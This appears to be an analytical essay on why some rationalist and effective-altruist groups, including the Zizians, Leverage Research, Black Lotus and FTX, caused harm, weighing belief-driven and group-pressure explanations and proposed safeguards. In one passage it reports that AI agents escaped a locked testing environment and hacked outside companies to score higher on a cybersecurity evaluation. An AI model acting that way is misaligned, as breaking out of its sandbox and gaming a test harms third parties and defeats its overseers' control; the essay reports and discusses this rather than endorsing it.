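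Brennan points out that the Zizians had argued for their theory seriously and coherently long before anyone was hurt. Brennan also admits that the group has no former members to interview, so any account of its inner workings is "inherently speculative". That caution is hard to reconcile with Brennan's next claim, that the interviews are "unequivocal" that decision theory was the reason for the violence.

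Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, caused harm without weapons. Its researchers developed Connection Theory, which was supposed to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. They charted one another's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which a person resolves to tell the truth and then says what they "really" believe. The harm came when people acted on the results. Someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship, even if they had only been irritated that day.

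When Connection Theory turned out to be incomplete, the researchers at Leverage tried bodywork and other practices, and some came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time, many came to believe that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. Even deciding whose turn it was to fetch the groceries meant taking somebody's belief in demons into account. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

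Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose members borrowed a metaphysical system from the roleplaying game *Mage: The Ascension*. Its leader, Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist, taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others. Dill would dissect every choice an outsider made for its hidden motive. One interviewee called this ideology the worst harm of Black Lotus, worse than the sexual violations or the pressure to take drugs. The interviewee needed a long time to learn to trust people again.

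Brennan connects these cases through two rationalist virtues. Brennan defines the first, taking ideas seriously, as noticing all the implications of a belief and acting on them. The second, "agency", means pursuing your goals even by unusual or rule-breaking means. Brennan thinks the two are dangerous together because nobody has tested what happens when you act on a new theory of decisions or of the mind, whereas an enormous number of people have tried doing normal things. Brennan still wants rationalists to keep both virtues, and credits them with early warnings about COVID-19 and AI.

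Taylor gave Brennan a blunter explanation. She said rationalists often conclude that mainstream thinking is bad and that they should work things out themselves, and then "some people aren't actually smart enough to form very good conclusions". She also said, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." Her first point describes the problem Scott Alexander worried about, a person convinced by a bad argument. Her second describes a different problem, close to Habryka's view, in which the person may never have examined the argument and has only swapped one authority for another.

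### Habryka's theory

Habryka (2023), in *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy*, argues that the wish to fit in explains most of the extreme behaviour among effective altruists (EAs) and rationalists, and also why most people are so conventional. He thinks that about 90% of people would adopt extreme beliefs or take part in violence if the people around them rewarded it enough. In his view, most never do because groups that push their members to extremes make enemies or destroy themselves, so the groups that survive are mostly moderate.

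1. There is a fairly normal social group.
2. It forms around a demanding standard, such as devotion to God or helping as many people as possible.
3. Members who show that they live by the standard gain respect, and a vague consensus about who is living up to it decides who belongs.
4. At first this looks harmless, like a local meetup.
5. If members are insecure enough, or compete for something scarce, each feels pressure to show more devotion, often at great personal cost.
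6. People who don't want to live up to the standard leave, which raises it for everyone who stays.
7. The remaining members race to outdo one another, giving up more and professing more and more extreme beliefs.

The sixth step is what Yudkowsky called evaporative cooling in his older essays on cults. Suppose five members have devotion levels of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the average is 6. If the two least devoted leave, the average rises to 8 although nobody has changed their mind. The member at 6, who used to be typical, is now the least devoted and has to do more or leave.

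Habryka argues that a group's standard is whatever everyone believes everyone else believes it to be. A member who privately thinks the standard is foolish may still find it safest to do whatever looks devout. Even a group of intelligent people can therefore enforce a rule that hardly any of them would defend.

Habryka puts at most 50% probability on the whole theory as an explanation of the Zizians, Leverage and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, though it is still his leading guess. He wrote it partly to argue against calling these groups cults. A commenter called titotal had listed features that effective altruism and the rationalist community share with cults, including a higher purpose, jargon, odd rituals and an expected apocalypse, and thought a bad leader could easily add the missing ones. Habryka answered that religions and universities are also full of ritual and jargon, and that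 FTX did enormous harm although it "just wasn't that much of a cult". Titotal replied that far more of these incidents seemed to happen among rationalists, and in the San Francisco Bay Area, than among effective altruists elsewhere, which a general wish to fit in doesn't explain. Another commenter suggested that social pressure among other effective altruists mostly pushes people towards being boring.

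The sharpest disagreement came in the LessWrong comments on *My tentative best guess*, where a user who appears to be Iceman offered "a more straightforward model: taking ideas seriously isn't healthy." On this view, LaSota was one of the few people who acted on the idea that you should always behave as if someone were simulating you to learn how you make decisions. Iceman also used himself as an example, saying he had read the Sequences, found the arguments convincing, given a six-figure sum to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and had "basically nothing to show for it". He thought that people who join a group to fit in are safe, like churchgoers who come for the company and ignore the religion.

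### The same cases under both explanations

Habryka expects the most insecure members to do the most extreme things, whereas Iceman expects this of the members who care most about the ideas. Snyder's case seems to support Iceman's view. Brennan writes that before Snyder's arrest, he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she had little opportunity to pressure him. But Barmann reports that Snyder also had ties to Youngblut, and friends can exert pressure without a leader. If Snyder did what prosecutors allege, his case is stronger evidence against control by LaSota than against the wish to belong.

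The Zizians had held their theory for years, which is also moderate evidence that beliefs led them to harm. It is only moderate because, on Habryka's account, people profess extreme beliefs to show devotion, so group pressure would also produce a long record of professing them.

A LessWrong commenter made a better argument for group pressure by questioning whether the acts followed from the beliefs. The commenter argued that killing one member's parents does nothing about the threat of AI torturing every future animal, and thought such acts made more sense as a way for a leader to bind followers and gain status. Iceman replied that if you believe someone is simulating you, you will react violently to every slight, because each reaction shows what kind of agent you are. Both explanations fit, and courts have established so few facts that it is hard to choose between them.

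Leverage allows a closer comparison, because its small research groups shared an employer, a theory (Connection Theory) and often a home. Interviewees told Brennan that some groups stayed basically normal to the end while others fell into cycles of abuse in which "everyone was a victim and everyone was a perpetrator." Groups that worked on something external, such as a cryptocurrency called Reserve, did better than those that spent ten hours at a time analyzing each other's minds. Harm therefore depended on how much of the day people spent applying the theory to one another and whether anything outside the group could show them they were wrong, since exposure to the theory alone wasn't enough to cause it.

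This doesn't clearly favour Habryka, since the worse groups had both more of the theory and more of the pressure. The groups also kept their research secret from each other, so the healthier ones couldn't check the worse ones. Leverage disliked firing people and instead moved those who fitted badly from group to group, which may have concentrated the trouble in some groups.

At Black Lotus, the leader, Dill, seems to have mattered most. One interviewee still cherishes the beautiful experiences he said the camp produced when Dill was away, even though the members were thinking in terms of the same roleplaying game. When a follower objected to something, Dill would ask several others about it, and if only one agreed with Dill, he sent that person to talk to the objector. The interviewee who blamed the ideology was describing the worst harm it did, not why people accepted it.

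Benton House, the first rationalist group house, is a problem for both explanations. Its founders meant it to recruit talented young rationalists, and its members believed the future of the universe was at stake. One of them, Mike Blume, arrived lonely and out of work, and told Brennan that he used to get himself out of bed by thinking the future depended on it. By Brennan's account, the people around him helped him learn real skills and become less depressed, and he now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. Blume took the community's central idea as seriously as anyone. He also lived with people who shared a demanding standard, which on Habryka's account should have put him at risk.

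The members of Benton House don't seem to have held any belief that required them to hurt someone or distrust all outsiders. That suggests the two explanations can be combined. Taking ideas seriously makes people act more on their beliefs, good or bad, and a closed group can give them a terrible belief and remove the people who would have argued against it.

Taylor's account fits this combination. She worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and wrote that most of what people condemned at Leverage also happened around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality. As more people there came to expect human-level AI soon, MIRI became secretive, and managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. Colleagues discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when such AI would arrive, because public discussion might bring it sooner. One person told her that doubting the short forecasts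 meant thinking she was better at reasoning than Yudkowsky. Taylor had a psychotic break in October 2017. She asks whether it is any surprise that, after more than a year of this, she came to believe she could destroy everything through "subtle mental movements". Her fear followed from an idea about the danger of information, but she learned that idea at work from people whose approval mattered to her, under rules that made it hard to ask anyone else about it.

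### How little the cases can show

This evidence comes from only a handful of groups. Brennan's ten interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. Those ties helped Brennan get unusually frank answers, but they also make the sample far from random. People are also unreliable about their own motives, and a rationalist may find it easier to say they followed an argument than that they wanted to be liked.

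Nobody has measured whether rationalist groups go wrong unusually often, either. That would require counting all of them, including the uneventful ones, and counting abusive workplaces, churches and shared houses among people of similar age and circumstances. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", because a murder with a philosophical justification gets more attention than an ordinary one. Taylor, writing about Leverage and MIRI, similarly thinks that normal companies often damage their employees too, and that calling a group a "cult" obscures this.

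Selection could produce the same pattern without beliefs or group pressure. Another commenter on Habryka's post suggested that people already looking for something to panic about are drawn to the claim that AI will probably kill everyone. Someone replied that Leverage had little to do with AI, and that LaSota's beliefs didn't depend on it much.

### FTX

The two sides disagree most about FTX. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, after it had used customers' money to cover losses at Alameda, its sister trading firm. A year later, a New York jury convicted FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, of fraud.

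Iceman blamed Bankman-Fried's belief about the St. Petersburg paradox. You toss a coin until it lands heads, and win $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, then ¼ × $4, without end), so someone who cares only about expected value should pay any price to play. Most people conclude that something is wrong with caring only about expected value. Iceman said that Bankman-Fried repeatedly accepted the paradox's conclusion in interviews and held that you should keep taking double-or-nothing bets.

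Another commenter imagined a financier who accepts an 89% chance of losing everything for an 11% chance of multiplying their fortune by ten. The bet looks favourable because its expected value is 0.11 × 10, or 1.1 times the stake. If the financier stakes everything on three such bets in a row, the expected value rises to about 1.33 times the original fortune, but the financier has a 0.13% chance (0.11³) of becoming a thousand times richer and otherwise loses everything.

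The commenter said this is rational for someone who values each extra dollar as much as the last. A gambler who wanted the fastest long-run growth would stake only about 1% of their money each time. Someone replied that nobody values every extra dollar equally, and that Bankman-Fried, who said he did, was probably confused about the mathematics.

Other readers denied that the paradox had much to do with it. Accepting risky bets with a positive expected value doesn't commit you to bets with a negative one, and Bankman-Fried could have let Alameda fail and kept a successful exchange. One reader called FTX "a totally ordinary financial crime", because stealing customers' money doesn't require a philosophy. This is the simplest explanation of the fraud, though his views on risk may help explain the size of the gamble.

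There is also little evidence here for Habryka's theory. One participant had heard that there was an inner circle of 5 to 15 people and that anyone outside it lost most of their power. Another said that many of the staff who were sensible about risk had left early or in one mass resignation. These departures look like evaporative cooling, but people also leave companies because of an unfair boss or a disagreement about strategy.

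The argument about FTX led to a more general one. A commenter wrote that Bankman-Fried discredits expected utility theory no more than the self-help author Deepak Chopra discredits quantum mechanics. Someone replied that people will always misapply theories now and then. If these mistakes are more often catastrophic than the mistakes of people who imitate what has worked before, then people guided by theory will cause more catastrophes. This is a serious objection to taking ideas seriously because it applies even if the ideas are correct. The answer was that sensible people use theories successfully all the time, and that grandiose people invent theories to justify what they already wanted to do.

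### Whether Newsome's post played a part

Brennan names taking ideas seriously as a rationalist virtue but never mentions Newsome or the 2010 post. Iceman's comment also uses the phrase without mentioning either. Another commenter in the same thread names a different early LessWrong post, Goetz's *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, as close to their own explanation. The virtue Brennan criticises is closer to Luise's definition than to Newsome's because it includes acting on every implication.

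Showing that the post had influence would require something like Muehlhauser's account of his career change, in which he quotes Newsome's definition and says how he acted on it. Brennan reports no such account from the Zizians, Leverage or Black Lotus. Several of Brennan's interviewees instead blamed Yudkowsky's Sequences, which they said contain the raw material for a cult. Taylor likewise recalls that her colleagues at MIRI arranged their "life decisions around the content of the LessWrong Sequences".

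## What the episodes imply for acting on arguments about AI risk

Critics can cite the Zizians and Leverage in two different arguments about AI. One is that the worry about AI must be wrong because of what some people who hold it have done. The other is that people who act on the worry need safeguards, whether or not it is right.

The groups' conduct doesn't show that the worry about AI is wrong. Whether a machine could design a better machine, and whether anyone could control the result, depends on facts about machines. By Bayes' theorem, the groups' conduct should lower your probability for the claims behind the worry only if such conduct is more likely when those claims are false. A closed group in a shared house can go wrong about equally easily whether or not they are true.

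The conduct does matter if you believe in the danger partly because clever people you know believe in it. Suppose you give a claim a probability of 0.2 and then learn that a community endorses it. If the community endorses true claims three times as often as false ones, you should raise your probability to 0.43. If its record suggests it endorses them only 1.2 times as often, you should raise it to 0.23. Leverage's belief in demons belongs on the rationalists' record, but so do their successes, and Brennan thinks they have been most clearly right about external events, not human nature. That is a reason to trust them more about AI than about whether a housemate is secretly manipulating your mind. The record also matters less the more of the argument you can check without relying on them.

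### What acting on strange conclusions has achieved

In *Taking Ideas Seriously (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name ozymandias, Brennan (2025) calls taking ideas seriously the most dangerous of the effective altruist beliefs in that series, but defends it. Brennan argues that people who follow social norms never do worse or better than their society, and that nobody would have abolished slavery if nobody took ideas seriously.

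Brennan's more recent example is COVID-19, which rationalists took seriously while many others were saying that masks didn't work and only hypochondriacs worried. Brennan gives no count of who said what and when. In *no one in my org puts money in their pension*, a memoir of life among people worried about AI, a housemate of the narrator fills his cupboard with soup on the advice of internet rationality forums, apparently because he is worried about the virus. The others roll their eyes. If the forums had been wrong, he could still have eaten the soup. His action was inexpensive, harmless and easy to undo, so we can learn little from it about whether to act on strange conclusions when the action is expensive, harmful and hard to undo.

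Abolition is a better test because the stakes were enormous. But the view that slavery was wrong was unusual only among people who weren't enslaved, and former slaves could describe what was wrong with it. Nobody can describe a future catastrophe from experience. Abolitionists also disagreed about what to do, and being right about slavery did not settle the question. Many petitioned and boycotted sugar, whereas John Brown's party killed five pro-slavery settlers in Kansas in 1856.

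Selection bias is also a problem, because people remember successful reformers and forget most of the others. As ozymandias points out, people who reorganise their lives around an argument include donors to charity, Buddhist monks, libertarians who have read Ayn Rand and Marxists who have read *Das Kapital*. Their views contradict one another, so whatever you believe, you have to think most of them made major mistakes. Newsome's 2010 list has the same problem. His concern about AI now looks farsighted, but he also wanted people to take molecular nanotechnology and world economic collapse more seriously, and hardly anyone cites those as early warnings.

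Suppose 100 groups act on strange conclusions. Ninety waste their time, a loss of 1 each, five do harm of 100 each, and five achieve reforms worth 200 each. The total is +410. Counting only the reforms would give +1,000, and counting only the disasters would give −500. Nobody knows the real numbers, or even whether the real total is positive. In this example, preventing half the harm would add 250, more than one extra reform would. So someone who accepts Brennan's defence still has a strong reason to want safeguards.

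### How far the worry has spread

In 2011, even LessWrong readers needed an explanation of why Muehlhauser had changed careers over I. J. Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment about a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

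The signatories had new evidence. A week earlier, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. This supports a premise that people in 2010 could only argue for, that a capable system may pursue its target by means its makers never intended, though it doesn't show that AI will kill everyone.

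On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, as the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham read out part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, a government body, which Byrne (2026) reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development, but that how far the process will go is "highly uncertain". Good's idea that machines would help to design machines has therefore partly come true, but nobody knows whether an intelligence explosion will follow.

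The signatories' agreement is weaker evidence than 1,171 independent judgements would be, because they work in a few companies, read much of the same material and talk to one another. They know the technology unusually well, but they may also have an interest in making it sound powerful. Their request is also modest. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, which someone could sign while thinking disaster unlikely.

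Still, the agreement makes it hard to dismiss the worry as one held only by a strange subculture. It also leaves people who hold it less isolated. In 2021, the memoir's narrator meets a doctoral student who feels "really lonely and a bit crazy" because his whole laboratory treats the danger as science fiction. Someone in that position has an obvious reason to seek out a small group of believers, but by 2026 they could talk to colleagues instead.

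### Pascal's mugging

XiXiDu's worry in 2011, about tiny guessed probabilities and huge stakes, is usually called Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky coined the name in 2007 for a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger demands money and threatens to use magical powers to harm a vast number of people if you refuse.

Suppose you can either save 900 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion. The gamble has an expected value of 1,000 lives (a trillion divided by a billion), so someone who only maximises expected value must let the 900 die. If you object that the chance is really one in a trillion, the person making the offer can raise the prize to a thousand trillion lives. Promising a larger number takes no effort, so they can always raise the prize faster than you can lower the probability.

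A reader in the 2011 discussion responded by promising to reward anyone who refused a mugging, and punish anyone who paid, by twice whatever the mugger had threatened, adding "Trust me." There is about as little reason to believe this promise as the original threat. When evidence is that weak, you can usually invent an equal and opposite possibility, so the calculation can't guide your choice.

The usual case for working on AI risk doesn't depend on such odds. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers about the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The median answer, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These are guesses, and they can't be precise if they change with the wording, but people insure their houses against much smaller chances of fire.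 At 5%, the expected loss is 400 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, without counting future generations. At 1%, it would still be 80 million.

The odds are tiny again when one person asks what they should do. Suppose a career in AI safety would lower a 5% risk by one part in a million. That would save 400 lives in expectation, but the chance that this career makes the difference is one in 20 million. This may still be a good reason to choose the career, just as a small chance of deciding an election can be a good reason to vote. But the "one part in a million" is much harder to estimate than the odds of deciding an election, and anyone who wants your money or obedience can give you an inflated estimate.

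### When nothing else seems to matter

Brennan writes that when people believe AI will soon cause extinction unless someone makes a heroic effort, they can find it hard to see the point of being a nurse, a notary or a novelist. Most people don't have the skills to be AI researchers or policymakers, so they attach themselves to any project that might help. With luck they get rejections and small grants, but some end up in a harmful group. Some decide that their own failings keep them from preventing extinction, and will then do almost anything to fix themselves.

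The arithmetic is the same as in Pascal's mugging. If the future is worth 10 billion units and your sleep, savings and friendships together are worth 100, then a one-in-a-million chance of saving it is worth 10,000, a hundred times as much as everything you would give up. Other people's objections become negligible in the same way. Dill persuaded some members of Black Lotus that he would achieve fantastic things once he was no longer depressed, so no amount of their time, money or care seemed too much to give him.

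A person familiar with the Zizians told Brennan that such stakes cause "small things to seem very big", and big things to seem about the same size as small ones. A quarrel over the dishes then seems to call for the same intensity as a gunfight with the police. The belief is also flattering. Real work on a large problem involves paperwork and small changes to code, but a group with a vague, almost magical project can keep feeling heroic because nothing ever shows that it has failed.

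None of this follows from the claim that AI is dangerous. If the risk of extinction is 5%, there is still a 95% chance that you will need your pension. To conclude from the danger that they should neglect everything else, a person must also believe that disaster is nearly certain or that they, or their leader, will probably determine whether it happens. The evidence for either belief is usually much weaker than the evidence that AI is dangerous.

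### Safeguards against bad arguments

Several of the proposed safeguards assume that people did harm because an argument convinced them. The simplest is to refuse certain acts, such as murder, whatever the argument, which Brennan calls following "ethical injunctions". Suppose that 100 people each conclude that a killing would do good. One is right and saves ten lives, while each of the other 99 causes one death. The net loss is 89 lives, although all 100 found their reasoning equally convincing. They would have done better to follow a rule against killing than to trust their own judgement.

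But if the one correct killer would save a thousand lives, the same sum comes out at +901. With the whole of humanity at stake, almost any error rate seems acceptable. So if people keep the rule only while the arithmetic supports it, it fails where it matters most. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026), in *The train to crazy town*, answers that people should distrust the arithmetic itself. Calculations in favour of breaking basic norms are so often wrong, he argues, and so hard for the person making them to check, that you should expect violence to damage the cause it is meant to serve. That seems right about AI, where a murder would discredit the people asking for caution and leave the technology unchanged. But this is still an empirical belief, and a clever enough person can argue themselves out of it, so a flat refusal to use violence is probably safer, though cruder.

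Such a refusal would not have protected the people at Leverage, who harmed one another through long conversations, none of which looked like a crime. Brennan's advice may help more here. It is to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, and Brennan is most suspicious of chains that end in permission to hurt people or in the claim that nothing else matters. The advice needs care, because you can make any argument look weak by dividing it into more steps. Good's argument is fairly short, and the steps from "AI is dangerous" to "so I should cut off my friends" deserve more suspicion than it does.

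Effective altruists speak of a "train to crazy town", on which each plausible step takes you to a stranger conclusion, and argue about where to get off. ozymandias quotes a rule from another essay that a conclusion which is both speculative and fanatical is a sign that something has gone wrong. A conclusion is speculative if it depends on a lot of theory beyond what anyone has observed, and fanatical if acting on it means being willing to spend all available resources even if success looks unlikely. By this rule, a few people may study how to trade with infinitely many aliens whom nobody can ever contact, but a whole movement shouldn't. The rule also explains why work on AI risk could reasonably receive more money as the evidence became more concrete.

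In an earlier essay, McLaughlin objects that there may be no principled place to get off the train to crazy town, because accepting even a little of the reasoning may commit you to the unwelcome conclusions. ozymandias concedes that effective altruists apply the rule in an unprincipled way. Chappell proposes dividing resources among moral outlooks roughly in proportion to their credibility. An outlook judged 5% credible would get about 5% of the money, so a mugger couldn't take everything by claiming higher stakes. Somebody still has to judge which outlooks are credible enough for a share, and Chappell offers no formula for that. But a mistake does much less damage if it can misdirect only a small part of the budget.

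### Safeguards against the group

None of this helps a person who adopted the argument because their friends did and never examined it. If the wish to belong caused most of the harm, people need protection from depending on one group. In *My tentative best guess*, Habryka recommends belonging to more than one, and thinks even a second very intense group would help. He also suggests surveying members to learn whether they really share the group's standard. Brennan advises having several friends who aren't rationalists, and checking a surprising belief with someone you didn't meet through the group.

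Outsiders can be wrong too, as the housemates were about the soup. They help by asking for reasons and by being there if you leave the group. Habryka warns that secrecy removes this check, and mentions people who work on dangerous technologies they can't discuss. Outside friends can't correct a decision they aren't allowed to hear about, whether it is made at an AI company or in a group house.

Brennan's advice to keep work, housing and therapy separate also addresses pressure. Leverage gave many of its researchers meals, transport, friends and help in mental health crises, and handled their post. Some found themselves helpless after they left. If your employer is also your landlord and your therapist, you can lose your job, your home and your therapist over one disagreement. Keeping them separate would do little to protect someone drawn in by a blog, as Snyder may have been.

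External tests of success should help under either explanation. A programmer whose code doesn't run finds out that it's broken, however much other people approve of it, and members of a group can earn respect for results instead of devotion. The Center for Applied Rationality tried its techniques on outside volunteers, usually for about an hour, and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to leave people better off. Nobody can test a theory of human extinction that way, but people who work on AI risk can check their forecasts and test whether their methods catch misbehaving systems. The test has to measure the right thing, however. FTX's enormous valuation was an external measure of success, and it reassured investors until the exchange collapsed.

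Nobody has tested whether any of these safeguards reduces harm. In *Byrne Hobart and Dwarkesh Patel on hardcore believers*, Patel recalls Hobart's remark that many belief systems limit the damage their most committed members can do, as when Christians make them monks. Yet monasteries break several of the safeguards, since they combine work, housing and spiritual care, and often cut their members off from outsiders. Habryka notes that monks who compete in devotion may end up meditating all day, which can hurt them but mostly doesn't harm anyone else. Effective altruists and rationalists instead compete to have large effects on the world, so their most devoted members are more likely to harm other people when they are wrong.
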